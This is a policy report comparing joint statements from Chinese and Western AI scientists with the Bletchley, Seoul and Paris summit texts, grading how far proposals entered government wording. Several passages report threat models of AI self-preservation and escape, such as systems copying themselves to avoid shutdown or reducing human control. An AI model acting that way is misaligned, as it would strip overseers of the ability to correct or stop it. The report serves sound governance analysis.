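# Scientist-dialogue proposals and the texts of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

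## The scientist dialogues and the three summits

Since October 2023, senior AI researchers from China and Western countries have met outside official channels and issued joint recommendations on the most severe risks of AI. Over roughly the same period, governments held three AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), in Seoul (May 2024) and in Paris (February 2025), and adopted written texts at each. The researchers addressed much of their advice to governments, so readers can compare the two sets of documents to see how much of it governments took up.

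In this report, a scientist dialogue is an unofficial meeting of researchers from rival countries that produces recommendations that bind no government. A summit text is a declaration, statement or set of commitments that governments, or in one case companies, adopt at a summit.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Diplomats distinguish Track I, the official contact between governments, from Track II, in which academics, former officials and other private citizens from the same countries talk unofficially. Because Track II participants do not speak for their governments, they can explore positions that no ministry has approved, but they cannot make commitments on their governments' behalf. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on research into Track II diplomacy to advise people who organise international meetings on AI safety. Fynn Heide was by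 then helping to run a series of such meetings.

That series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua dean and former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Russell's research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), was a partner in the event along with the non-profit FAR.AI and the Ditchley Foundation. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the CHAI press release that carried the joint statement, states that one purpose of the meeting was to "inform intergovernmental processes".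 It came out on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened.

Further dialogues followed in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024) and Shanghai (July 2025). The Safe AI Forum, a US non-profit, has organised them since Beijing. Heide and Conor McGurk founded it after working on the Ditchley meeting, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It began as a project inside FAR.AI and later became independent. Each time it has worked with local hosts, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2024 and the Berggruen Institute in Venice.

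Nineteen people signed the Ditchley statement, 24 the Beijing one and 31 the Venice one, according to the lists published by the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Most of the core signatories are computer scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award and Nobel laureate, who has signed every statement since Beijing. Governance scholars such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins, have also signed, as have some people from AI companies. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic signed in Venice. A few signatories hold public posts, though they attend in an unofficial capacity. The Venice list includes Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's AI safety institute, and Ong Chen Hui, a senior manager at the country's digital regulator.

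The organisers' programme includes time for the scientists to present their statement to officials. In Beijing the scientists settled their statement on the first day and spent the second with senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the developer 01.AI. FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says the officials "expressed enthusiasm". That is the hosts' impression, and they did not name the officials. In Venice the scientists presented their text to a group of policymakers and policy experts that included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who also signed it. The organisers' accounts of the two meetings mention no serving American official.

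After Venice, FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quoted Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the convenors, as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference in drawing up policies and regulations. He did not name a particular policy in the quoted remark. It is easier to document that some people worked on both the dialogues and the summits. Bengio, for instance, went on to chair the scientific report that the UK government commissioned at Bletchley.

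IDAIS is one channel among several. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and a Chinese partner brought former officials and experts to Beijing in October 2025 for the eighth round of a broader series, and published the outcome as the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). AI Safety Connect holds meetings alongside AI summits and the UN General Assembly. The Digital Watch Observatory's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* covers one at which Russell spoke alongside Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD. Singapore's government organises scientific exchanges, and the second, in May 2026, led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Official talks between Washington and Beijing have produced less in writing. Scientists from both countries had already issued two joint statements when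 the two governments held their first meeting on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That meeting produced no joint statement, China-US Focus (2024) reported.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the summit aimed to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI". About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended.

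Three documents from those two days matter here, and they carry different weight. The UK government published the first as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight attending countries, including China, the United States and the UK, agreed to it, as did the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Journalists such as James and Suleiman (2023), in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, described the countries as signing it, although the heading on the official list refers only to countries "represented".

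On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing new models. Ten countries, the EU and the leaders of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed the resulting chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among the backers. The third document, the Chair's Summary, is the host's own record of the discussion. An idea that appears only there was discussed at Bletchley, but the countries did not agree to it.

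The Bletchley declaration defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models", along with narrower systems whose abilities could cause harm. The definition moves with the technology, so a model at the frontier in November 2023 is far behind it now. Six months later, the working definition at Seoul covered only general-purpose "models or systems", according to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024).

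Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they can no longer correct or stop it. The UK used the phrase in its Chair's Summary. The countries agreed on milder wording in the Bletchley Declaration, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment is the fit between what a system does and what people want from it. The scientists at Ditchley had been blunter and saw a serious risk that future systems "may escape human control altogether".

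An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks. The UK announced its own at Bletchley and called it the world's first. Other countries followed, and several institutes have since changed their names, including the UK's, which is now the AI Security Institute.

### Seoul, May 2024

The UK and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with most meetings online. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page presented it as a continuation of Bletchley, but the hosts widened the subject from safety to include innovation and inclusivity. The summit produced four texts, which are often loosely called "the Seoul Declaration". They need to be distinguished because different parties agreed to each, and the strongest language on risk is not in the declaration.

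On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US) and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, a short political text setting out their common aims. They annexed to it the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which covers joint research and links between safety institutes. The same ten countries had backed the Bletchley statement on testing, so an inner group without China had existed since the first summit.

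The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the longest of the four texts and the most specific about severe risks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints all three government texts with their full lists of signatories. The ministerial list omits Brazil, China and Ireland, which were on the Bletchley list, and adds Mexico and New Zealand. China's government, academics and companies took part in person, according to the UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), which gives no reason why China did not sign.

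The remaining text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains promises by AI companies to manage the risks of their most capable models and to be open about how they do it. On the summit's opening day, the UK government announced that sixteen companies had signed, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by February 2025. The Chinese firm was Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing scientists' statement two months before the summit.

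### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit, renamed the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. Participants came from more than 100 countries. The official aim was to advance the public interest and narrow digital divides, and safety became one of several topics, alongside energy, jobs and competition. The governments adopted a single general text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. According to a footnote in the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the statement covers only civilian uses of AI, as the earlier summits did.

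The copy of the Paris statement that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that day that neither government had immediately explained why. Of the 27 countries behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 21 also signed in Paris. The other six were the US, the UK, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

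| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | China | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and company leaders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
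| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies; others later | Companies only | Companies only | Companies only |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No | No |

Only the text in the first row was endorsed by both the United States and China. The two governments next signed the same text from this summit series in New Delhi in February 2026, a declaration with 86 signatory countries. Critics found it too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

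### Why the texts do not bind, and what they do

States take on legal duties towards each other mainly through treaties, which they draft as such, sign and usually ratify at home. None of the summit texts has that form, and none contains a ratification clause, a procedure for checking compliance or a penalty. Governments chose verbs of intention ("resolve", "affirm", "recognise", "plan") and added qualifiers that leave them discretion. The two- or three-page Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. When the EU member states endorsed the Paris statement by written vote, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) notice recorded the matter as "Approval of an NBI", short for non-binding instrument.

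Several participants at Bletchley suggested that companies' voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course". The commitments companies made at Seoul six months later were also voluntary.

Texts like these can still lead to further work. The countries at Bletchley backed a scientific report on AI risk without a treaty, and that report is now a series. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reports more than 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 nations, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Governments also use the texts to set themselves tasks. The ministers at Seoul named work they hoped to finish before Paris, so outsiders can check whether they finished it on time. And once an agreed text defines a term such as frontier AI, negotiators at the next meeting can start from that definition.

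When a promise is public, people can also see when it isn't kept. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four large developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the UK's institute that access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited the report when covering the Seoul commitments. The British government had no legal means to enforce the earlier agreement.

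## What it means for a proposal to enter a government text

The scientists asked governments for specific things, such as a register of powerful models or a worldwide network of research institutions. Readers can compare the documents to see how closely a summit text matches one of these requests, but they can rarely tell from the documents alone whether governments wrote the words because of the scientists.

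### A scale of uptake

Uptake means that a proposal from scientists appears in a summit text. The table illustrates its five grades with an invented proposal that governments should share reports of serious AI accidents.

| Grade | What the summit text contains | Usual verbs | How it might read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither the idea nor its topic | None | No mention of accidents |
| 1 | The topic | Any | "AI accidents are a growing concern." |
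| 2 | The specific idea | recognise, acknowledge, note, encourage | "We recognise the value of sharing accident reports." |
| 3 | A stated intention by governments to act on the idea | resolve, plan to, intend to | "We plan to share accident reports." |
| 4 | A duty that governments accept, with a date or a responsible body | commit, agree, undertake | "We commit to share accident reports through the OECD from January." |

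Grade 2 text is more specific than grade 1 text: a sentence about accidents would fit dozens of policies, while one about sharing reports fits only one. From grade 3 upwards, governments say what they themselves will do. The duty in grade 4 is political, not legal.

Some of the firmest promises came from companies. Companies and governments need separate grades where only the companies accepted a duty, because a promise by OpenAI or Zhipu AI does not bind the US or Chinese government.

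The scale draws on research on soft law, agreements that lack some or all of the features of binding law. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes hard from soft law on three dimensions, each a matter of degree. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or an international agency, to interpret and apply the rule.

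An agreement can be high on one dimension and low on another. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a settlement between Western and Soviet-bloc states, was explicitly non-binding and delegated little authority, yet its terms were fairly precise. The AI summit texts all rank lowest on obligation and differ mainly in precision. Precision separates grade 1 from grade 2 and also covers the date in grade 4. The responsible body in grade 4 is a weak form of delegation, because in practice it might be an institute that writes guidelines, which has much less authority than a court.

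Precision matters more between states than inside one. A domestic court can work out what "due care" requires, but few international texts have a court to interpret them. Abbott and colleagues point out that the governments a vague norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves, and argue that vagueness is generally deliberate. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue more broadly that states often prefer softer arrangements for their own advantages. A low grade therefore doesn't show that negotiators tried and failed to get something stronger.

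### Reading the verbs

Negotiators fight over single verbs. The best-documented case comes from the 2015 UN climate treaty, which is unrelated to the Paris AI summit. In the final hours, the French hosts proposed a text under which developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission targets, while developing countries "should" step up their efforts. The United States could not accept "shall". After hurried talks, the treaty's secretariat declared the word a typographical error and changed it to "should". Rajamani (2016), who worked on the secretariat's drafting team, describes the episode in *The 2015 Paris Agreement*.

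She uses the term "non-obligations" for the softest clauses of that treaty, in which the parties "recognise" or "acknowledge" something but promise nothing. These clauses correspond to grade 2 at most. She doesn't dismiss them, because they put a shared understanding on record and developing countries had to work hard to get some of them included.

Grades in the middle of the scale are harder to interpret. The US Government's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advised American negotiators to keep "shall", "agree" and "undertake" out of non-binding texts and to use phrases like "intend to" or "expect to". So a grade 3 verb in a text the United States signed may reflect routine legal caution rather than reluctance about the idea. Companies cannot make treaties, so they have less reason to avoid these words. At Seoul they did "undertake" to develop their models responsibly, and they promised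 to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, according to the text reprinted in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The duty to publish has a deadline, so it earns a 4 for the companies.

Specialists classify some verbs differently. A research group at the University of Toronto has assessed since 1996 whether G7 governments keep their summit promises. Under its current rules, set out in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), "commit", "agree", "pledge" and "seek" count as politically binding. "Encourage" and "support" count only in some contexts, and "welcome" and "urge" do not count. Rajamani, by contrast, puts "strive", which is close in meaning to "seek", among the verbs that only recommend. For borderline verbs, it helps to look at the words that follow.

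In the version of the Seoul Ministerial Statement that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprints, the ministers say four times that they are "committed" to something, always in the sections on innovation and inclusivity and never in the section on safety. One of these commitments is to "supporting an environment conducive to AI-driven innovation". The verb is strong, but it would be hard to name a government that was failing to do this, so the phrase doesn't reach grade 4.

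On severe risks, the same ministers used a weaker verb but set a more definite task. They "plan to" work with others to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The clause gets a 3 because the date applies only to an ambition.

Only the adopted text should count towards a grade, because announcements tend to make such clauses sound a grade stronger. The UK government's press release about the ministerial statement opened with "27 nations commit to work together on severe AI risks". The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* went further, although the ministers had not used the term "red lines". Coverage also strengthened the shorter Statement of Intent that leaders adopted the day before. The UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International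 Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) page gives the leaders' wording as a "shared ambition to develop an international network" on safety science, while UKTIN's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network* reported that the agreement "has committed nations" to launch one.

A high grade also does not predict what governments will do. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could still test whether harder rules produce more of it. The G7 record suggests that firm wording helps a little at most. Kokotsis reports in *G7 France* that governments complied with 86% of the energy commitments they made in strongly binding language and 81% of those they made in weak language. Even that gap is hard to interpret, because governments may reserve strong language for things they already intend to do.

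Weak wording can also grow stronger with time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was an aspirational text, and states later turned much of it into a binding covenant. A United Nations rapporteur studying non-binding agreements says they can still have some legal effects. Wording that reaches grade 2 one year may give negotiators the starting point for grade 3 the next.

### A match is not yet influence

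Claims of influence are common in writing about the dialogues. For example, the UN's International Telecommunication Union states in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that consensus statements such as those from Ditchley and Beijing "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". This may be true, but a match between two documents can have several other explanations, and how much it proves depends on which words match.

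Generic wording is very weak evidence that a proposal entered a government text. The scientists at Ditchley called for global cooperation, and the governments at Bletchley wrote that many AI risks are "best addressed through international cooperation", but almost any group of diplomats would have written this about almost any cross-border problem. Sometimes the two texts use the same words with different meanings. The Ditchley statement calls AI safety a "global public good", an economist's term for something that benefits everyone and that nobody has enough reason to pay for alone. The Bletchley countries wanted science to serve "policy making and the public good", where "public good" means the general welfare.

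Distinctive wording is better evidence. In the text carried in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists at Venice proposed a "Safety Assurance Framework" and suggested making market access conditional on compliance with global standards. Few people would arrive at that combination independently, so its appearance in a summit declaration a few months later would probably not be a coincidence.

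Even when the wording matches, the scientists and the governments might both have taken it from somewhere else. The definition of frontier AI is an example of borrowed language. Bletchley's "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" became "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" in the Seoul company commitments. The wording before these phrases is also nearly the same, including "a wide variety of tasks". The similarity is too close to be chance, but it doesn't show that either the companies or the governments persuaded the other. The British government was involved in both summits, so a shared drafter would be enough to explain it.

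Governments can also influence what scientists propose. Scientists who want governments to listen may ask for what they know officials are already considering. The Ditchley group hoped to inform governments, so it had good reason to find out where official work was heading.

A strong case for influence would need the scientists' version to come first, early enough for negotiators to use it. It would also need wording that is rare elsewhere and a known route from the scientists to the drafters. The best evidence would be successive drafts in which the wording changes after the scientists speak, or a negotiator's account.

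A proposal may have had influence even if nothing in the final text matches it. A scientist might convince an official who then loses the argument with other delegations, or who acts on the advice at home. Negotiation among 28 countries also tends to remove unusual phrases, so an idea that came from the scientists could reach the final text in generic language.

### The "network" at Ditchley and Bletchley

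The scientists' call for a global network looks at first like a clear success. In the statement issued with the CHAI press release on 31 October 2023, they wrote that "we need a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions". The next day the countries at Bletchley resolved "to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety".

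The verb "resolve" suggests grade 3. It was the strongest word the countries used about their own plans, and it occurs four times in the declaration on the UK government's website, always about cooperation, research or dialogue. The clause has no date, budget or responsible body, so it can't be a 4. It is a weak 3, because the countries resolved only to "support" the network, which they said "encompasses and complements" existing as well as new collaboration. A government could fairly claim to be doing its part by continuing research projects it already had.

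The governments' phrase lacks two things that were in the scientists' phrase. The first is the institutions. Somebody has to found the members of a network of dedicated institutions and give them staff and budgets, whereas a "network of scientific research" could consist of people who read each other's papers and meet at conferences. The countries did not mention AI safety institutes in the declaration, not even the new British one.

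The scientists also wanted the network to cover governance, but the countries gave it only research and left policy to each state. They planned "respective risk-based policies across our countries" and noted that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". This division is unsurprising in a text that both China and the United States had to accept, since a shared governance body might one day tell a government what to do, while shared research restricts it little. The grade of 3 therefore covers only the research half of the proposal, and the grade for an international network of governance institutions is 0.

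The match is weak evidence of influence. The wording is ordinary, and the two phrases share no run of words longer than two ("network of", "AI safety"). The timing also makes copying from the published statement very unlikely. Twenty-eight countries and the EU had to agree to the declaration, and one day would not have been enough to draft a new clause and clear it with China, the United States and the EU. Officials usually settle such texts before their leaders travel, as they seem to have done for Bletchley. For the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) went to the member states' representatives on 4 February, and all of them had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council's later notice.

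The scientists could plausibly have passed the idea on earlier, in private. They had met at Ditchley earlier in October, and one signatory, Sana Khareghani, had headed the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. But neither the press release nor the declaration records any such contact.

A common source is at least as plausible. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament reports that the government gathered views from "hundreds of UK stakeholders" before the summit. McCarron's *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit* quotes the government as saying that the declaration met objectives it had set for the event, including a process for "greater scientific collaboration". If the hosts already wanted countries to do safety research together, they could have chosen the word "network" without Ditchley's help.

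## The order of events, 2023 to 2024

The Ditchley statement came out too late for officials at Bletchley to copy from it, but the scientists had met earlier in October, and several of them had been signing public warnings since the spring. The table lists the scientists' statements alongside the official milestones up to the end of 2024.

| Date | Scientists | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter for a pause in training the largest models | |
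| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on the risk of extinction | |
| June 2023 | | UK announces its summit |
| 25 September 2023 | | UK publishes the summit's scope and objectives |
| 16 October 2023 | | Date on a draft of the Bletchley text |
| 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley meeting | |
| 24 October 2023 | First version of the paper on managing AI risks | |
| 25 October 2023 | | Officials' target for final Bletchley wording |
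| 31 October 2023 | Release of the Ditchley statement | |
| 1–2 November 2023 | | Bletchley summit |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing meeting | |
| 20 May 2024 | Final version of the paper, in *Science* | |
| 21–22 May 2024 | | Seoul summit |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice meeting | |
| November 2024 | | First meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes |

The dates of the Ditchley meeting are the least certain. CHAI's release places it only "earlier this month", and the dates 18 to 20 October come from a citation in the report by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU. For Beijing, the ITU's dates match those in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). The Venice dates appear on the organisers' page, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

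### The open letters of spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, organised the March letter, which asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a "global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the chief executives of the three main AI developers signed it. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against extinction risk, reproduces the statement. Bengio and Russell signed both the March letter and the May statement, and Tegmark later signed the Ditchley statement.

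Both letters came before the UK announced its summit, so they could have influenced the decision to hold one. Matt Clifford, an investor and one of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave MPs a different reason a week after it. He said that existing systems had already surprised their makers and that developers would release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times the investment (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, transcript, 2023). He did not mention the letters in that explanation, though they may have helped make ministers attentive.

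The March letter and the May sentence offered little that a drafter could use. The May sentence contained no policy, and the March letter's main demand was a pause, which the countries at Bletchley did not take up. Those countries also wrote of "catastrophic" harm and avoided the word "extinction".

### Four conditions for an argument from timing

To argue from the order of events that scientists influenced a summit text, one needs four things to be true:

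1. The scientists made their statement before governments adopted the text.
2. Officials could still change the text at that point.
3. The people drafting it knew of the statement.
4. They then changed the text in the direction of the statement.

If all four conditions hold, influence is likely, although something else might have prompted the same change in the same weeks. Meeting only the first is very weak evidence, since everything published about AI in the summer of 2023 came before the Bletchley Declaration.

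| Statement and official step | Scientists first? | Text still open? | Drafters knew of it? | Text changed in its direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 letters and Bletchley | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Unknown |
| Paper on managing AI risks and Bletchley | By eight days | For about a day | Possibly | Mostly the opposite |
| Ditchley and Bletchley | By one day in public | For about five days, in private | Possibly | Mostly the opposite |
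| Beijing and Seoul | By ten weeks | Probably | Probably | Unknown |
| *Science* version and Seoul | By one day | Hardly | They could have read the 2023 version | Unknown |
| Venice and the institute network | No, governments announced the aim in May 2024 | Only the details | Singapore's institute did | Unknown |

### The Bletchley draft of 16 October

The best evidence on drafting is a Bloomberg report of 19 October 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), in which the reporters said they had seen a leaked draft of the summit text. The draft was dated 16 October and was circulating among the attendees. Officials aimed to settle the wording by 25 October, and a person familiar with the matter told the reporters that the British government was already close to a final version.

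So the text was still open when the scientists met, but not for long. If they finished on 20 October, they had about five days to reach officials privately before the target date for completing the text. They released their public statement six days after that date. Officials might have missed their target, but 28 countries and the EU would have had little time for new ideas in the last week of October.

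Bloomberg's story on the governments' leaked draft came out on the second day of the Ditchley meeting, according to the ITU's dates, so the scientists there could have read parts of the draft in time to respond to them in their own statement.

Comparing the passages that Bloomberg quoted with the declaration on the UK government website shows what changed.

| Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
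|---|---|
| "AI must be designed, developed, deployed, and used" in a safe way | "AI should be designed, developed, deployed, and used" in a safe way |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

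Most of the changes that negotiators made after the scientists met softened the text. They replaced "must" with "should", much as negotiators at the climate talks eight years earlier had replaced "shall" with "should". The word "dangerous", which occurs four times in the quoted passages, does not appear in the declaration.

The change to the passage on control matters most for the scientists. The draft described AI systems that might seek influence at people's expense, which is close to the Ditchley warning that future systems could escape human control. The declaration instead described an unintended mismatch with what people want. Negotiators removed the quoted wording closest to the scientists' view in the same two weeks that the scientists were pressing it.

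Bloomberg quoted only parts of the draft, so the comparison cannot show when the clause on a research network was added. The reporters did see documents showing that the European Commission was pushing for a process of international collaboration on frontier AI safety, so the Commission is another possible source for the clause. The scientists may have stopped the text from becoming milder still, since "catastrophic" survived, but no published account credits them with this.

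### What British officials knew

British officials knew at least one of the Ditchley convenors, Bengio, well before October. Emran Mian, a senior official at the UK's technology ministry, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that officials had got to know him through the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce, the forerunner of its safety institute. Clifford said in the same session that he had done "some track 2 work" while preparing for the summit, but did not name the dialogue.

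Clifford also visited Beijing before the summit. In the ChinaTalk interview *Matt Clifford*, he recalled a presentation at the Beijing Academy of AI, whose chairman, HongJiang Zhang, signed the Ditchley statement. The academy's staff discussed AI systems that copy themselves and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Clifford was struck by how closely their list of risks resembled the one in Western online forums, but said he did not know how much of the resemblance was causal. Officials could therefore have encountered the scientists' ideas in several ways without seeing the statement.

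They were also hearing from many other people. Mian listed events with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade body techUK, and Fortune (2023) described a "flurry of lobbying" before the summit. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, claimed some credit for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the US think tank he then led. He wrote that its staff had argued for an international expert panel and for testing models before release, and had helped outline an AI institute. His account needs some care, because he also wrote that China had signed the commitment on testing, whereas Clifford told MPs that the British had always planned that session for "like-minded" countries only.

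Clifford declined to discuss the negotiations in detail, but he gave MPs a general reason for the declaration's mildness. Speaking about finding common ground with China, he said, "We obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". He described to ChinaTalk a "thin" global layer of agreement and a thicker one among Western countries. His account fits the changes between the draft and the declaration, though he did not say which country had asked for them.

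### One paper before two summits

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* appeared on 24 October 2023 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023). Many of its authors were also involved in the dialogues, including all four Ditchley convenors. Hinton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari were among the other authors. The final version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), has 25 authors.

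"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argues that AI systems better than people in many critical fields could arrive within this decade or the next. It estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. Its main concern is autonomous systems that pursue goals nobody intended, which can happen because training signals only imperfectly capture what developers want. Such a system might gain people's trust, acquire money or copy itself to other computers to avoid being shut down. Companies might also hand over control voluntarily, because those that kept paying people to check AI decisions would lose to competitors that didn't.

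They ask large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, close to the one-third demand in the Ditchley statement. They also propose rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress could still accept such rules, since the strict requirements would apply only if the capabilities appeared. They want companies to make "if-then" commitments until governments have regulations in place. These are promises to take specific safety measures if their models show specific dangerous capabilities.

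Carrier Management (2023) noted that the paper's first version came out a week before the Bletchley summit. That was one day before officials aimed to settle the declaration's final wording, so the paper could hardly have changed it unless the officials had seen a copy in advance. The version in *Science* came out on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. By then the authors' universities were using the summits to explain why the paper mattered. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), the co-author Philip Torr said it was time to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

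The next day, companies at the Seoul summit accepted commitments that resemble the "if-then" idea. The paper was published too late to explain the resemblance, but officials and companies had been able to read its first version for almost seven months. In the same Oxford release, Russell called for strict regulation by governments, "not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". The companies' commitments were voluntary, so they came closer to the paper's stopgap than to its main proposal.

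### Beijing, Seoul and Venice

The Beijing dialogue had the best timing of those held before the Seoul summit. Scientists agreed on red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should have, ten weeks before the summit. If work on the Seoul texts followed a similar timetable to Bletchley's, officials had ample time to use the red lines.

The negotiators probably also knew of the Beijing statement. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the British approach to Bletchley and was a lead negotiator for Seoul, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* page. He would have had good reason to follow a dialogue involving Bengio, who was by then chairing the scientific report for the summits. But without a dated draft of the Seoul texts, it is impossible to tell whether negotiators changed them after the Beijing meeting.

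Government leaders at Seoul announced the aim of forming a network of AI safety institutes almost four months before the scientists met in Venice, so the Venice group cannot have supplied the original idea. It could still have influenced the network's work, since the head of Singapore's institute signed the group's statement.

### How summit dates shaped the scientists' calendar

The British government announced its summit four months before the Ditchley meeting and published the summit's objectives in September. The scientists then released their statement "ahead of the highly anticipated AI Safety Summit", according to CHAI's press release. The paper was also released twice, each time near a summit, and the Vector Institute advertised in *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) that the second release "coincides with" the Seoul summit. Clifford thought the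 summits also influenced the dialogues, telling ChinaTalk that Bletchley had "enabled and amplified a lot of track two dialogue".

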